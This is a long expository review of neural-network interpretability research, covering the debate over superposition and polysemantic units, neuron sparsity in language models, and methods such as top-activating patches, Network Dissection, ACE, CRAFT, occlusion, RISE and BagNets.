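Cammarata attributes some units' varied responses to "recursive generalization", in which a unit starts with one pattern during training, then extends to neighbouring patterns, and from those to others. In his example from a language model, a unit that detected the letters "iy" came to detect "diy" and then "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy" and seems unrelated to it unless one knows about the "diy" step.

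A unit that responds to both "iy" and "do it yourself" might still count as polysemantic by the definition in *Zoom In*. The disagreement is partly about how the combination arises. Under superposition, a network can put two features in one unit because they rarely interfere, so the pairing reveals little about either. If units grow by generalisation, researchers can discover the reasons for the combinations and have less need for a sparse autoencoder to separate them.

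Cammarata's main evidence that architecture was the problem comes from networks he trained. In the original InceptionV1, almost none of the units in the last layer were easy to interpret. The appendix to *Feature Visualization* had described that layer's pictures as mostly "nonsensical collages". Cammarata changed the architecture in ways that help deep layers learn, kept the model's size and training data the same, and judged 99–100% of the last layer's units easy to interpret.

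According to DeepTech深科技, the modern design is ConvNeXt, a convolutional network with residual connections. These connections add a layer's input to its output so that later layers can still use the input. InceptionV1 has no residual connections, so each module has to pass on everything that later modules will need.

Cammarata also trained versions of the modern network across a 300-fold range of sizes. The smaller ones had more general units, such as a single unit for many kinds of car, and the larger ones had separate units for particular cars. He reports that the units were broadly interpretable at every size. If a shortage of units made networks combine unrelated features, this should have been clearest in the smallest networks.

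To create a more severe shortage of units, 高 cut InceptionV1's module mixed3b from 480 units to 10 and retrained the network from scratch. He reports that all ten units were interpretable. One responded to curves and loops in general, whereas the original network had ten curve detectors for different angles. Two others covered a range of circular shapes. 高 also reports that features from sparse autoencoders responded to a range of inputs several times broader than the original units did, although researchers want narrower responses from a tool for separating mixtures.

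### Objections to the new reading

The squeezed layer is a weaker test of superposition than it first appears, because the hypothesis predicts that networks pack features together when those features are rare, and lines and curves appear in nearly every photograph. In the toy models, features that were always present did not share directions, however few hidden numbers the network had. A network could therefore have broad curve detectors and still use superposition elsewhere. Squeezing a later layer, where a typical feature might be "trumpet" or "dog's ear", would be a harder test of Cammarata's view. His small networks partly do this, since they also had fewer units in the later layers.

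Another possible explanation for the ConvNeXt results is that the modern architecture moved the overlapping features out of the units that researchers examine, instead of removing them from the network. A network with residual connections keeps a running total, to which each layer adds its output. In *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, Linsefors (2026) argues that features in transformers share directions in this total but not in the units that compute each layer's contribution, partly because the total needs compression more and partly because superposition everywhere would create too much interference. Her argument concerns language models, but ConvNeXt has a similar structure.

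InceptionV1 has no such running total, so its units have to store information as well as compute with it. That could make superposition more likely in its units than in ConvNeXt's. A redesigned network whose units each respond to one feature is good evidence that polysemantic units can be avoided, but it isn't enough to show what caused them in the original network.

Some evidence from AlexNet, an older vision network, also counts against treating units as the natural pieces. *Neuron-Based Explanations of Neural Networks Sacrifice Completeness and Interpretability* compares AlexNet's units with its principal components, the directions along which the activations vary most, and finds that explanations based on principal components are more complete and easier to interpret. AlexNet has no residual connections either, so Cammarata could attribute this to its architecture. The result shows that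 AlexNet spreads information across units. It doesn't show that AlexNet stores more features than it has units, because principal components are at right angles to one another and don't outnumber the units.

A flexible enough description can cover almost any set of images. Cats, cars, flames and jets of water can all contain a V, but so can open books, birds in flight and the corners of most roofs. The V-shape interpretation may fit only the images that suggested it, so to support it, researchers have to show that these other things also excite unit 55.

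Cammarata accepts that the share of units with a single meaning depends on what counts as "one thing" and on how weak an activation can be and still be included. A useful control would be to apply the same procedure to random directions in the same layer. If researchers found a unifying description for 95% of those directions, a score of 99% for the units would mean little.

DeepTech深科技 likewise cautions that superposition has theoretical and experimental support, and that the essay hasn't overturned it. The toy models still show that superposition can happen. Cammarata's case against it is strongest for the two famous examples in InceptionV1, because he helped find the original evidence and offers a specific alternative explanation for each.

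### Evidence from language models

Most of the measurements in the debate since October are of language models, specifically their MLP neurons, which are in the part of each transformer layer that processes one word or word fragment at a time. Cammarata counts a neuron's positive and negative activations as separate "poles". He estimates that in the language model Qwen3-32B, about 90% of poles have one main job, about 7% have two related jobs, and 2–4% remain unexplained. In 2023, a project he had started at OpenAI found only about 1.7% of neurons interpretable in an older model. The models, tools and standards all differed, so the two figures don't measure how much more interpretable networks have become.

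A description of a neuron is more convincing if it predicts what will activate the neuron. DeepTech深科技 reports a test on 200 random neurons in which AI agents used each neuron's description to write texts that should activate it and similar texts that should not. Among the descriptions that the researchers could evaluate, 76% of the texts that should activate the neuron did so strongly, compared with 11% of the texts that should not. A description can pass this test and still miss some of what a neuron responds to, because the agents only wrote texts that the description suggested.

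Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) followed up the essay in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, a study of one model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. Switching off the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations at each step raised the model's prediction error by only 2.9%. Most neurons had a single role, or one role that mattered far more than the others. But the researchers, who include Cammarata, state that some neurons are genuinely polysemantic.

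inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, tested whether the sparsity holds across 23 language models. Allowing the same 2.9% rise in error, the largest Gemma 3 model needed a smaller share of its neurons than the smallest did, 21.5% against 37.9%. The number it needed for each word fragment nevertheless rose from about 14,000 to about 286,000. The 7.8% that Tigges and colleagues kept also left out a group of neurons that is always switched on. Counting that group, the model kept about 18% of its active neurons.

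These numbers measure how many neurons a researcher would have to interpret to explain one prediction, and for large models that count is still daunting. They don't measure whether any one neuron has several unrelated meanings, since a computation could involve 286,000 neurons that each do one clear thing.

Other work supports using neurons more directly. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, found that MLP neurons are as sparse a set of features as those from sparse autoencoders. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, looked at what neurons add to a model's output rather than what activates them. They found that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled.

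One of their neurons is active for a question about a password-cracking tool and for another about the author of a Gospel. The tool is called John the Ripper and the Gospel is John's, and in both cases the neuron pushes the model towards the word "John". Someone who saw only the inputs, which have almost nothing in common, could easily call the neuron polysemantic. The example makes Cammarata's kind of explanation more plausible in general, but it is not evidence about what unit 55 responds to in a photograph.

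### Tests that could settle the question

For unit 55, researchers could vary shape and content separately. The two readings make opposite predictions for images such as these:

| Image | If the unit detects V shapes | If it detects cats and cars separately |
|---|---|---|
| A plain V drawn in lines | Strong activation | Weak activation |
| A V-shaped jet of water | Strong activation | Weak activation |
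| Cat's eyes and whiskers in a round face | Weak activation | Strong activation |
| A shiny car front with a rounded outline | Weak activation | Strong activation |

Cammarata's examples of flames and fireboats already suggest that the unit responds to a V shape. But if a flame activates the unit only a tenth as much as a cat's face does, the V shape is at most part of the explanation. The unit might also respond best to a combination of features, such as a V shape with fur on it.

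The unit's incoming weights provide a separate check. If the unit detects V shapes, it should receive strong positive input from earlier units that detect slanted edges and pointed shapes, and these inputs should account for its response to both cats and cars. If it combines unrelated features, one group of inputs should account for its response to cats and a different group for its response to cars.

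The two explanations for superposition in InceptionV1 more generally differ most clearly in what they predict about retraining. Researchers could train the same architecture several times from different random weights and compare which features share a unit. If the network combines features only because they rarely interfere, very many other pairs would work equally well, so cats should seldom share a unit with car fronts again. If the network combines cats and car fronts because of their shape, units that respond to both should keep appearing.

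## Real image patches that show what a unit detects

A researcher can search a collection of photographs for the patches that activate a unit most strongly, instead of synthesising an image for it. These are called top-activating patches. They contain nothing added by a regulariser or generator because they come from real photographs, but they can contain a lot that has no effect on the unit.

### Collecting the patches

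For a channel, the procedure is:

1. Choose a collection of images, preferably ones the network did not train on.
2. Run each image through the network and record the channel's highest activation and its position.
3. Rank the images by that activation and keep the top few.
4. Work out which pixels lie in the receptive field of the neuron at the recorded position.
5. Cut out those pixels and display the patches side by side.

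Step 4 only takes arithmetic. If two layers each have filters 3 pixels wide and a stride of 2, a neuron in the second layer has a receptive field 7 pixels wide, which moves 4 pixels for each step along that layer. With columns counted from 0 and no padding, the neuron in column 5 covers pixel columns 20 to 26.

The ranking rule affects which images appear. Suppose a channel has 16 positions. One photograph gives an activation of 10 at a single position and 0 elsewhere, and another gives 1 everywhere. The first has the higher maximum, but the second has the higher average (1 against 0.625). Researchers who rank by the average will therefore see more textures and backgrounds, which fill a picture, and fewer small objects.

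### How much of the patch matters

Most of the pixels in a deep neuron's receptive field have little influence, because few paths connect them to the neuron. In one dimension, with three layers of filters 3 pixels wide, the seven pixels in the receptive field have 1, 3, 6, 7, 6, 3 and 1 paths. In two dimensions, the horizontal and vertical counts multiply, so the central pixel has 49 paths and a corner pixel has one. If all the weights are equal, changing the central pixel has 49 times the effect of changing a corner pixel.

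Luo, Li and colleagues (2017), in *Understanding the Effective Receptive Field in Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*, show that the influence approaches a bell curve as the number of layers grows. For n layers of filters k pixels wide with equal weights, the curve's standard deviation is

√(n(k² − 1)/12)

The spread doubles from about 1.4 pixels with three layers of 3-pixel filters to about 2.8 with twelve, while the full receptive field grows from 7 pixels to 25. These figures assume equal weights, which trained networks don't have. Luo and colleagues also found that the effective field grows during training, so it has to be measured for a real network.

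In *Object Detectors Emerge in Deep Scene CNNs*, Zhou, Khosla and colleagues (2014) measured which parts of an image a unit responds to by covering up small areas of photographs. They used two networks with AlexNet's design, one trained on ImageNet and the other on 2.4 million photographs of 205 kinds of scene. For each unit, they took the images that activated it most, out of 200,000, and made about 5,000 copies of each. Each copy had an 11-pixel-wide square of random pixels in a different place, on a grid with steps of 3 pixels. The drop in activation for each copy showed how much the covered area mattered. They centred the maps of these drops on the position of the strongest response and averaged them over the unit's top images.

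| Layer | Full receptive field (pixels) | Measured, scene network | Measured, ImageNet network |
|---|---|---|---|
| pool1 | 19 | 17.8 | 17.9 |
| pool2 | 67 | 37.4 | 36.7 |
| conv3 | 99 | 52.1 | 51.1 |
| conv4 | 131 | 60.0 | 60.4 |
| pool5 | 195 | 72.0 | 70.3 |

In the last of these layers, the measured field covers only about 14% of the full field's area, so a patch cropped to the full field consists mostly of pixels that hardly affect the unit. However, the measurement can miss features that matter. If a unit responds fully to either of a dog's eyes, covering one eye at a time doesn't change its response, and the eyes will appear irrelevant on the map.

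Zhou and colleagues then paid online workers to name the units. Each worker saw a unit's top 60 images, cropped to the active region, wrote down the common theme and marked the images that didn't fit. In each layer, about 60% of the units had a theme that fitted more than three quarters of their images. The scene network had more object detectors than the ImageNet network, although it was trained without object labels. Six of its units each responded to a different type of lamp.

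### Projecting an activation back to the pixels

Even a tightly cropped patch doesn't show which of its contents the unit responded to. Zeiler and Fergus addressed this with a deconvolutional network, which runs the layers in reverse to turn one activation back into a pattern of pixels. The steps are:

1. Run the photograph through the network. At every max-pooling operation, store the position of the largest activation in each neighbourhood.
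2. Choose one activation in the layer of interest and set all the others in that layer to zero.
3. Undo the pooling by returning each value to its stored position and filling the rest of the neighbourhood with zeros.
4. Apply a ReLU.
5. Apply the transposed filters. These multiply each filter's weights by the value at each position and add the results to the patch that the filter originally read.
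6. Repeat steps 3 to 5 for each earlier layer until the values are pixels.

Suppose a 2×2 neighbourhood has the activations 1 and 4 in its top row and 2 and 0 in its bottom row. Max pooling passes on the 4, and the program stores its position, top right. If a value of 3 comes back down, the program puts it in the top right and sets the other three positions to 0. If the filter at that position is the 3×3 edge filter, step 5 produces a patch with −3 down the left column, 0 down the middle and 3 down the right, which is a picture of the edge.

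The projection is nearly the same as backpropagation, except in how it handles ReLUs. Backpropagation blocks a value wherever the ReLU's input was negative in the forward pass, while the projection blocks a value if the value being passed back is itself negative.

Zeiler and Fergus found the nine strongest activations of each channel across ImageNet's validation images, projected them back to pixels, and displayed the results beside the original patches. The second layer responded to corners and to combinations of edges and colours. The third responded to textures such as mesh, and to text. Channels in the fourth layer were more class-specific, and some detected dogs' faces or birds' legs. In the fifth layer, the projections showed whole objects, such as keyboards and dogs, in varied poses. The lower layers settled early in training, but the upper ones took 40 to 50 passes through the training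 images to develop.

The projections also revealed aliasing in AlexNet's second layer. Aliasing is a false pattern that appears when a layer samples fine detail too sparsely, and it was one reason Zeiler and Fergus redesigned the first layer. With the redesign, the network's top five guesses missed the correct class for 16.5% of validation images, down from 18.1%.

A projection looks like a piece of the photograph partly because the stored positions preserve the photograph's layout, so looking realistic isn't evidence that the projection is accurate. Zeiler and Fergus checked a few cases in their grey-square experiment. The channel's activation dropped sharply when the square covered the structure shown in the projection.

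### Naming units by overlap

Having people look at patches is slow, and two people may describe the same patches differently. *Network Dissection*, the method that Bau and colleagues used to compare units with random directions, replaces the viewer with a labelled dataset. The dataset marks which pixels belong to each of about 1,200 concepts, including objects, parts, materials, textures and colours. For each unit, the program:

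1. Collects the unit's activations at every position in every image.
2. Finds the threshold that only 0.5% of those activations exceed.
3. Enlarges each activation map to the size of its image and keeps the pixels above the threshold, which form the unit's mask.
4. Compares the mask with the labelled pixels for every concept.
5. Gives the unit the name of the best-matching concept, provided the match is good enough.

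The measure of the match is intersection over union. If M is the unit's mask and L the labelled region in an image, the score is

IoU = Σ|M ∩ L| / Σ|M ∪ L|

where both sums run over the images. Here is the calculation for the concept "lamp" and a dataset of three photographs:

| Photograph | Pixels in the mask | Pixels labelled "lamp" | Pixels in both | Pixels in either |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 300 | 400 | 200 | 500 |
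| 2 | 100 | 0 | 0 | 100 |
| 3 | 0 | 400 | 0 | 400 |
| Total | 400 | 800 | 200 | 1,000 |

The score is 200/1,000 = 0.2. The unit scores lower both because it responds in the second photograph, which has no lamp, and because it misses the lamp in the third.

Bau and colleagues counted a unit as a detector if its score exceeded 0.04, which is a low bar. If the mask and the labelled regions had the same total area, only about 8% of each would need to overlap to reach that score. However, the activation threshold that defines the mask makes high scores impossible for common things. A mask that covers 0.5% of all pixels can't score much above 0.1 on a concept that covers 5% of them, even if every pixel in the mask is correct.

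*Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network* (2020) reports a score of 0.09 for a unit in a scene classifier that locates aeroplanes. Real scores are often in this range. The training labels included "airfield", "hangar" and "runway" but not "aeroplane", so the network developed the detector while being trained only to classify scenes.

To test the names, Bau and colleagues asked people whether each one described most of a unit's top patches. They used only units for which people had already agreed on a description. In the last convolutional layer of a scene-trained AlexNet, people accepted 71% of the automatic names and 91% of the names that other people had written. In the first layer, they accepted 82% of the human-written names but only 37% of the automatic ones, mainly because the dataset has few words for simple patterns. The program can only choose names from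 its list, and it gave the name "crosswalk" to a unit that a person had described as detecting horizontal lines.

### Grouping patches into concepts

*Network Dissection* looks at one unit at a time and needs a labelled dataset. Ghorbani, Zou and colleagues (2019), in *Towards Automatic Concept-based Explanations*, start instead with one class and let the network's own activations sort the patches into groups. Their method, ACE, has four steps:

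1. Divide about 50 photographs of the class into segments at three scales, with 15, 50 and 80 segments per photograph, to capture objects, parts and textures.
2. Resize each segment to fill the network's input and record its activations in a late layer.
3. Cluster segments with similar activations, and discard those far from the centre of their cluster.
4. Score how much each cluster matters to the class.

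For the last step, ACE uses a score called TCAV. A simple classifier learns to separate the cluster's activations from those of other images, which gives a direction in activation space. The score is the share of the class's photographs for which a small step in that direction raises the logit. *FastCAV* (2025) finds the direction faster and gives similar explanations when used in ACE.

People found the clusters coherent. When asked to pick out the one image in six that didn't belong, they were right 99% of the time for ACE's clusters and 97% of the time for hand-labelled groups. For "police van", the lettering on the vehicle scored as important and the asphalt under it didn't, as one would hope. But for "basketball", the players' jerseys scored higher than the ball. Ghorbani and colleagues inspected 50 of the training photographs and found a jersey in 48 of them.

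ACE has to put each segment in a single cluster, even if the segment shows two things. It also discards rare segments, and the score counts only how often a step raises the logit, not by how much. Fel, Picard and colleagues (2022), in *CRAFT*, replace the clustering with matrix factorisation. They take all the images that the network assigns to a class, including those it gets wrong, and cut random crops from them. The activations go into a matrix A with one row for each crop and one column for each channel, averaged over positions. The program then looks for two smaller matrices that minimise

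½‖A − UWᵀ‖²,  with U ≥ 0 and W ≥ 0

where the double bars with the square mean the sum of the squared entries. Each column of W is a concept, described by how strongly it activates each channel. Each row of U lists how much of each concept a crop contains. Since no entry can be negative, concepts can only add to one another and never cancel.

Suppose the class is "chain saw" and the layer has three channels. The concept "engine" is (2, 1, 0) and the concept "tree trunk" is (0, 1, 2). A crop with activations (2, 2, 2) then has the row (1, 1) in U, so it contains one unit of each concept. ACE would have had to assign the crop to one concept or the other. The factorisation generally has more than one solution, so the concepts it returns are only one reasonable way to divide up the activations.

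If a concept makes no sense to the researcher, CRAFT takes the 10% of crops that contain it most strongly and factorises their activations again in an earlier layer. This can separate things that the later layer has combined, because later layers tend to merge everything that belongs to a class.

To find out which concepts matter, CRAFT multiplies each entry of U by a random number between 0 and 1, rebuilds the activations and runs the rest of the network. A concept's score, its total Sobol index, is the share of the output's variation that would remain if all the other multipliers were fixed. If the output were 3m₁ + m₂, where m₁ and m₂ are the multipliers for two concepts, the scores would be 0.9 and 0.1. Unlike TCAV's count, the score reflects the size of the effect.

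Fel and colleagues tested whether such explanations help people to predict a network's answers for new images. The figures below are averages over three sessions:

| Task | No explanation | ACE | CRAFT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Huskies and wolves (a biased network) | 62% | 71% | 94% |
| Leaves | 75% | 79% | 86% |
| Two species of fox | 60% | 47% | 52% |

On the fox task, people did worse with either method than with no explanation. Fel and colleagues chose this task because the network's errors were hard to understand. None of the heatmap methods they tried helped noticeably either.

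### Experts and language models as readers of patches

Sparse autoencoders produce thousands of features that each need a description, and researchers usually start with the patches that activate each feature most. In *Prototype-Based Multiple Instance Learning for Gigapixel Whole Slide Image Classification*, Sun, van Midden and colleagues (2025) trained a sparse autoencoder on the output of a pathology model that reads microscope images of tissue. Only 74 of its 2,048 features were ever active. For each feature, the researchers showed pathologists the ten most strongly activating patches out of 20,000 and asked them to name the feature. A pathologist judged that 75% of the features found in a breast cancer dataset and 86% of those found in a prostate cancer dataset had a single meaning.

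Five of the 74 features corresponded to artefacts in the images. When Sun and colleagues trained a cancer classifier on the features, three of the ten that contributed most on the prostate images reflected blur or the edge of the tissue, which had no diagnostic value. The researchers set the unwanted features to zero and retrained the classifier. Its accuracy rose from 90.7% to 92.6% on the breast cancer images and stayed at 91.6% on the prostate images. The names were therefore reliable enough to use, at least for removing features that a doctor would ignore.

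A language model that accepts images can also name what a filter detects. In *LLEXICORP*, Kůr, Bajger and colleagues (2025) gave GPT-4o six images for each of several filters in VGG16, with the active regions highlighted. It labelled one filter "circular holes or openings" based on images that included cassette reels and birdhouses, and the same filter was active on a lizard's eye. It labelled another "wooden cylindrical objects" based on images that included matchsticks and pipes. That filter contributed to a network's classification of a cheeseburger because it responded to the chips on the plate, so "wooden" described the example images but wasn't necessary for the filter to respond.

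Ferrando, Lopez-Cuena and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models Can Explain Visual Features via Steering*, propose a way to describe a feature without example images. They use a vision-language model, in which a vision network processes an image and passes the result to a language model. They give the model a blank white image, add the feature's direction to the activations at every position in a middle layer of the vision network (called steering), and ask the language model what it sees. Random directions of the same length gave much worse descriptions, so the answers depend on the feature.

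To score a description, Ferrando and colleagues had an image generator draw pictures from it and measured whether those pictures activated the feature. For the vision network of Gemma 3, a picture drawn from a steering description activated the feature more than a random photograph did 68% of the time. The figure was 79% for descriptions based on the top five images, with the active regions highlighted, and 84% for descriptions produced by steering while also showing the top images. Steering alone has so far worked less well than top images, and it shows how later layers interpret the feature rather than which images activate it.

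Researchers need to test a description of a unit on images that were not used to write it. *Understanding Contextual Bias in Agricultural CNNs Through Hidden-Neuron Concept Induction* (Dalal, Das and Akkamahadevi, 2026) did this for networks that classify photographs of crops. A program described neurons by measurable properties of the patches, such as edges and texture. Of 48,013 pairs of a neuron and a property, 27.4% held up on new images. The share was 40.2% in the middle layers and 12.0% in the deep ones. The properties are simple, so deep neurons may respond consistently to things the program could not describe.

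### When the patches share a background

A unit's top patches show what was present when it responded strongly, but not necessarily what caused the response. The nine top patches for one channel in the fifth layer of Zeiler and Fergus's network seemed to have nothing in common. Projections of the channel's activations back to pixels all showed the grass behind the objects. Without the projections, a viewer would probably have called the channel uninterpretable or polysemantic.

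The mistake is harder to notice when the patches also share an object. Suppose a unit has these average activations on four kinds of photograph:

| | Grass | Sand |
|---|---|---|
| Dog | 10 | 2 |
| No dog | 9 | 1 |

If grass adds 8 to a unit's activation and a dog adds 1, the top patches will be dogs on grass, and most people will conclude that the unit detects dogs. Looking at more top patches won't correct this mistake. A researcher has to compare photographs of dogs on grass, dogs on sand, grass without dogs and sand without dogs. If the dataset has no dogs on sand, someone has to find such photographs or make them by editing others.

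Ferrando and colleagues found language models making this mistake. In one case the model described a feature as a bird on a branch among blossoms, while steering gave a dense cluster of thin branches with berries. For 125 of the 300 features on which the two methods differed most, the model named an animal from the top images where steering had indicated a background. When the researchers hid everything outside the active regions instead of just highlighting those regions, the number fell to 23 for Gemma 3 and 19 for a second model. These features were selected for disagreement, so the figures don't show how common the mistake is overall. Hiding the surroundings also made Gemma 3's descriptions based on top images worse on average, lowering their score from 79% to 72%.

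Researchers can't assume that the background is irrelevant, because a network may use things that appear alongside an object to identify it. In the basketball example, the jersey mattered more to the network than the ball did. Dalal and colleagues cite an earlier study in which networks classified patches that were mostly background with better-than-chance accuracy in six of eight agricultural datasets.

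Synthesised images fail in a different way. If the dog in the example added nothing to the activation, gradient ascent would not produce one, but the top patches would still show dogs as long as dogs often stand on grass. With the numbers in the table, however, gradient ascent would produce both the grass and the dog, because the dog raises the activation slightly. It can also add details that raise the activation only in combinations that no photograph contains, as Cammarata suspects of the whiskers in the pictures for unit 55. So a patch can include things that have no effect on the unit, whereas a synthesised image can include things that have an effect but rarely matter in practice. Grass is a much safer interpretation if both show it than if only one does.

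Another reason Zeiler and Fergus preferred patches is that a single optimised image doesn't show how much the pattern can vary before the unit stops responding. Nine patches give some idea of this, but only for variations that are in the dataset and produce a response close to the maximum.

### What the strongest responses leave out

Top patches show only a unit's strongest activations. Nine patches out of 50,000 images, for example, are the top 0.02%. *Network Dissection* uses more, but it still names units based only on the strongest 0.5% of activations. Weaker activations also reach the next layer and can affect the network's output.

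*Are there any 'object detectors' in the hidden layers of CNNs* (2020) examines fifteen units in InceptionV1's module mixed4e that *Network Dissection* had identified as bus detectors. Nearly every image of a bus activated them, but so did 72–97% of the other images, depending on the unit. Unit 828, one of the clearest, had an average activation of 109 on images of buses and 18 on other images. If one image in a hundred showed a bus, buses would account for less than a tenth of the unit's total activation, even if all its top patches showed buses.

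Weaker activations barely affected the predictions of the language model that Tigges and colleagues studied. The same may be true of unit 828, but the top patches can't show whether it is. Researchers can see which patches produce the weaker activations by dividing the unit's activations into bands and taking random patches from each. If the middle bands contain distant buses, lorries and rows of windows, a moderate activation probably means weaker evidence for a bus. If they contain cats, the name "bus detector" describes only the unit's strongest activations.

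## Image patches as evidence for a model's decision

A unit may have little influence on a model's final answer, so knowing what it responds to doesn't explain a classification. To explain a decision, researchers look for patch evidence, the score for or against a class that a model derives from one patch of the image. They can get it in two ways, which *A Survey on Interpretability in Visual Recognition* (Wan, Gao and colleagues, 2025) calls passive and active interpretability.

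Passive methods probe a trained model from the outside, for example by covering part of a photograph and recording how the output changes. They work on almost any classifier, but researchers have to infer the evidence for a decision from the model's response to altered images. Active methods build a new model whose decision is the sum of scores for individual image patches, so researchers can read the exact evidence from the calculation, though only for the new model.

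### Covering parts of a photograph

The simplest probe is occlusion, the grey-square method of Zeiler and Fergus. A program slides the square across the photograph x and computes, for each position p,

E(p) = S(x) − S(x with p covered)

where S is the model's score for the class. A positive E means that the covered patch supported the class, and a negative E means that it counted against it.

One photograph shows a Pomeranian with a tennis ball. For most positions of the square, the network's top label was "Pomeranian". When the square covered the dog's face but left the ball visible, the evidence for the dog was gone and the label changed to "tennis ball".

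Zeiler and Fergus also used occlusion to test whether the network treats a part, such as the left eye, as the same thing in different photographs. They covered the same part of the face in five photographs of dogs and compared how the activations changed. In the fifth layer, the changes were more similar across dogs when an eye or the nose was covered than when randomly chosen regions were. By the seventh layer, this difference had almost disappeared.

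Covering one patch at a time can miss evidence that appears twice, such as a dog's two eyes.

### RISE and its random masks

Petsiuk, Das and Saenko (2018), in *RISE*, deal with this by covering many random combinations of regions. They define the importance of a pixel λ as

S(λ) = E[f(I ⊙ M) | M(λ) = 1]

Here I is the image and M is a random mask that holds 1 for each pixel to keep and 0 for each pixel to black out. The symbol ⊙ multiplies the two pixel by pixel, and f is the model's probability for the class. As *Explaining by Removing* (2020) puts it, the score is the mean prediction when the pixel is included. With N sampled masks, the program estimates it as

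S(λ) ≈ Σ f(I ⊙ Mᵢ)·Mᵢ(λ) / (N·E[M])

where E[M] is the average share of a pixel that the masks keep.

Suppose a network gives "dog" a probability of 0.8 if it can see at least one eye and 0.1 otherwise, and each eye has an even chance of being visible. Every mask that keeps the left eye scores 0.8, so its importance is 0.8, and the same holds for the right eye. A patch of carpet doesn't affect the probability, but the masks that keep it still show at least one eye three times in four, so its importance is (3 × 0.8 + 0.1)/4 = 0.625. RISE therefore finds both eyes, which single occlusion missed. An irrelevant region doesn't score zero, so a reader of the map should look at differences between regions.

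The masks have to be fairly coarse. If each pixel is kept or removed separately, a 224×224 image has 2^50,176 possible masks, and Petsiuk and colleagues warn that such pixel-level masks can act like adversarial noise. They instead draw a small random grid of 0s and 1s, enlarge it smoothly to the size of the image and shift it by a random amount.

RISE needs only the model's outputs, so it works even on a model whose weights are secret. Given a photograph of several sheep, ResNet50 predicted a cow as well as sheep. RISE's map for "cow" highlighted the only black sheep, and Petsiuk and colleagues suggest that the model made this mistake because its training photographs contained few black sheep.

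### Why masked images can mislead

A photograph with a grey square or black blotches on it is unlike anything in the training set, so training did not determine how the network should respond to it. If the score falls when a square covers a bird's wing, the network may have lost evidence from the feathers, or it may have reacted to the square.

Petsiuk and colleagues ran into this problem when they tested their maps. In their insertion test, the program reveals the pixels in order of importance and records how quickly the class probability rises. On a plain background, an oval revealed region could make the network predict "balloon". They therefore started from a blurred copy of the photograph, which has no sharp edges around the revealed region.

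Their deletion test removes pixels in the same order and records how quickly the probability falls. They replaced the removed pixels with a constant colour because blurring worked badly, as a good classifier could fill in a small blurred region from its surroundings. The best way to hide a patch therefore depends on the test, and a map that does well with one replacement may do worse with another. These tests can't fully validate an occlusion map, because they also use altered images.

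*Vocabulary Aligned Explanations for Computer Vision Models* (Mirhaji, Krishnaswamy and colleagues, 2026) uses occlusion in FLUENT, a system that explains classifications with rules written by experts. For a green metallic sweat bee, the rule requires a green head, a green thorax and pollen on the hind legs, and excludes a fuzzy body and dense hair on the hind legs. Separate predictors estimate whether each feature is present. To show a user what "pollen on the hind legs" means, FLUENT covers one patch of the image at a time and highlights the patch that lowers the pollen predictor's score most when covered. It shows features that should be absent by highlighting them in photographs of other bees.

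Some patch always produces the lowest score when occluded, even if the predictor barely reacts to any of them, so the highlight alone doesn't show that the patch matters. Mirhaji and colleagues also state that the chosen rule doesn't reconstruct the classifier's decision process. Their system uses occlusion to help people learn the vocabulary of an explanation, which is a more modest task than finding out why the network chose a label.

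### BagNets

In *Approximating CNNs with Bag-of-Local-Features Models Works Surprisingly Well on ImageNet*, Brendel and Bethge (2019) avoided using altered images by building BagNet, a network that can only use patches. The name comes from bag-of-words models, which classify a document by counting its words and ignoring their order. Before deep learning, many image classifiers counted visual features in the same way, and the best reached about 75% top-5 accuracy on ImageNet.

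A BagNet is a ResNet-50 in which 1×1 filters replace most of the 3×3 filters. A 1×1 filter doesn't widen the receptive field, so a neuron in the last convolutional layer sees a patch only 9, 17 or 33 pixels wide, depending on the version. The network then works in four steps:

1. Compute 2,048 features for each patch.
2. Apply the same linear classifier to every patch, which gives each patch a score for each of the 1,000 classes.
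3. Average each class's scores over all the patches to get its logit.
4. Apply the softmax function to the logits.

Suppose an image has four patches, and their evidence for "bicycle" is 5, 1, 0 and −2. The logit is the average, (5 + 1 + 0 − 2)/4 = 1. If a neutral patch with a score of 0 replaces the first one, the logit falls to (0 + 1 + 0 − 2)/4 = −0.25. The drop of 1.25 is a quarter of the first patch's evidence, and it would be the same whatever the other three patches contained. Real patches overlap, so changing some pixels alters several scores. The patches' contributions add up exactly to the logit but not to the probability, which also depends on the evidence for the other classes.

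The average also doesn't depend on where the patches are in the image. Brendel and Bethge point out that five unconnected wheels would therefore give such a model more evidence for a bicycle than an ordinary photograph of a bicycle would.

Despite this, BagNets classify ImageNet photographs well. The top-1 figures below come from *Visual Anagrams Reveal Hidden Differences in Holistic Shape Processing Across Vision Models* (Doshi, Konkle and colleagues, 2025).

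| Patch width (pixels) | Share of a 224×224 image | Top-1 accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 9 | 0.16% | 41.4% |
| 17 | 0.58% | 55.1% |
| 33 | 2.2% | 61.3% |

Brendel and Bethge report a top-5 accuracy of 80.5% with 17-pixel patches, which matches AlexNet, and 87.6% with 33-pixel patches. Accuracy depends little on the exact patch scores. When Brendel and Bethge replaced each score in the 33-pixel version with 1 if it passed a threshold and 0 otherwise, top-5 accuracy stayed within 3–4% of the original for some thresholds.

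Because the scores are exact, the patches with the most evidence for a class show what the model uses. For the tench, a large fish, these patches often show fingers against a greenish background, because anglers hold the fish up for the camera. Text is evidence for "book jacket", so the model makes mistakes on T-shirts and websites. Brendel and Bethge also looked at photographs that both a BagNet and VGG-16 got wrong. A photograph of a cleaver was classified as a "Granny Smith" apple, and the strongest patches showed the green edges of sliced cucumber, which look like apple in isolation.

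### Do ordinary networks decide in the same way?

BagNets show that small patches contain enough information to classify most ImageNet photographs, but an ordinary network may also use other information. A photograph of a cat contains both fur and the outline of a cat, so a network that recognises fur and one that recognises outlines could give the same answer. Brendel and Bethge therefore compared BagNets with ordinary networks in several ways.

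The correlation between the logits of VGG-16 and those of the BagNets was 0.70 with 9-pixel patches, 0.79 with 17-pixel patches and 0.88 with 33-pixel patches. The networks also tended to make more errors on the same classes. Both results would be expected if the networks worked in the same way, but also if some photographs were simply harder to classify than others.

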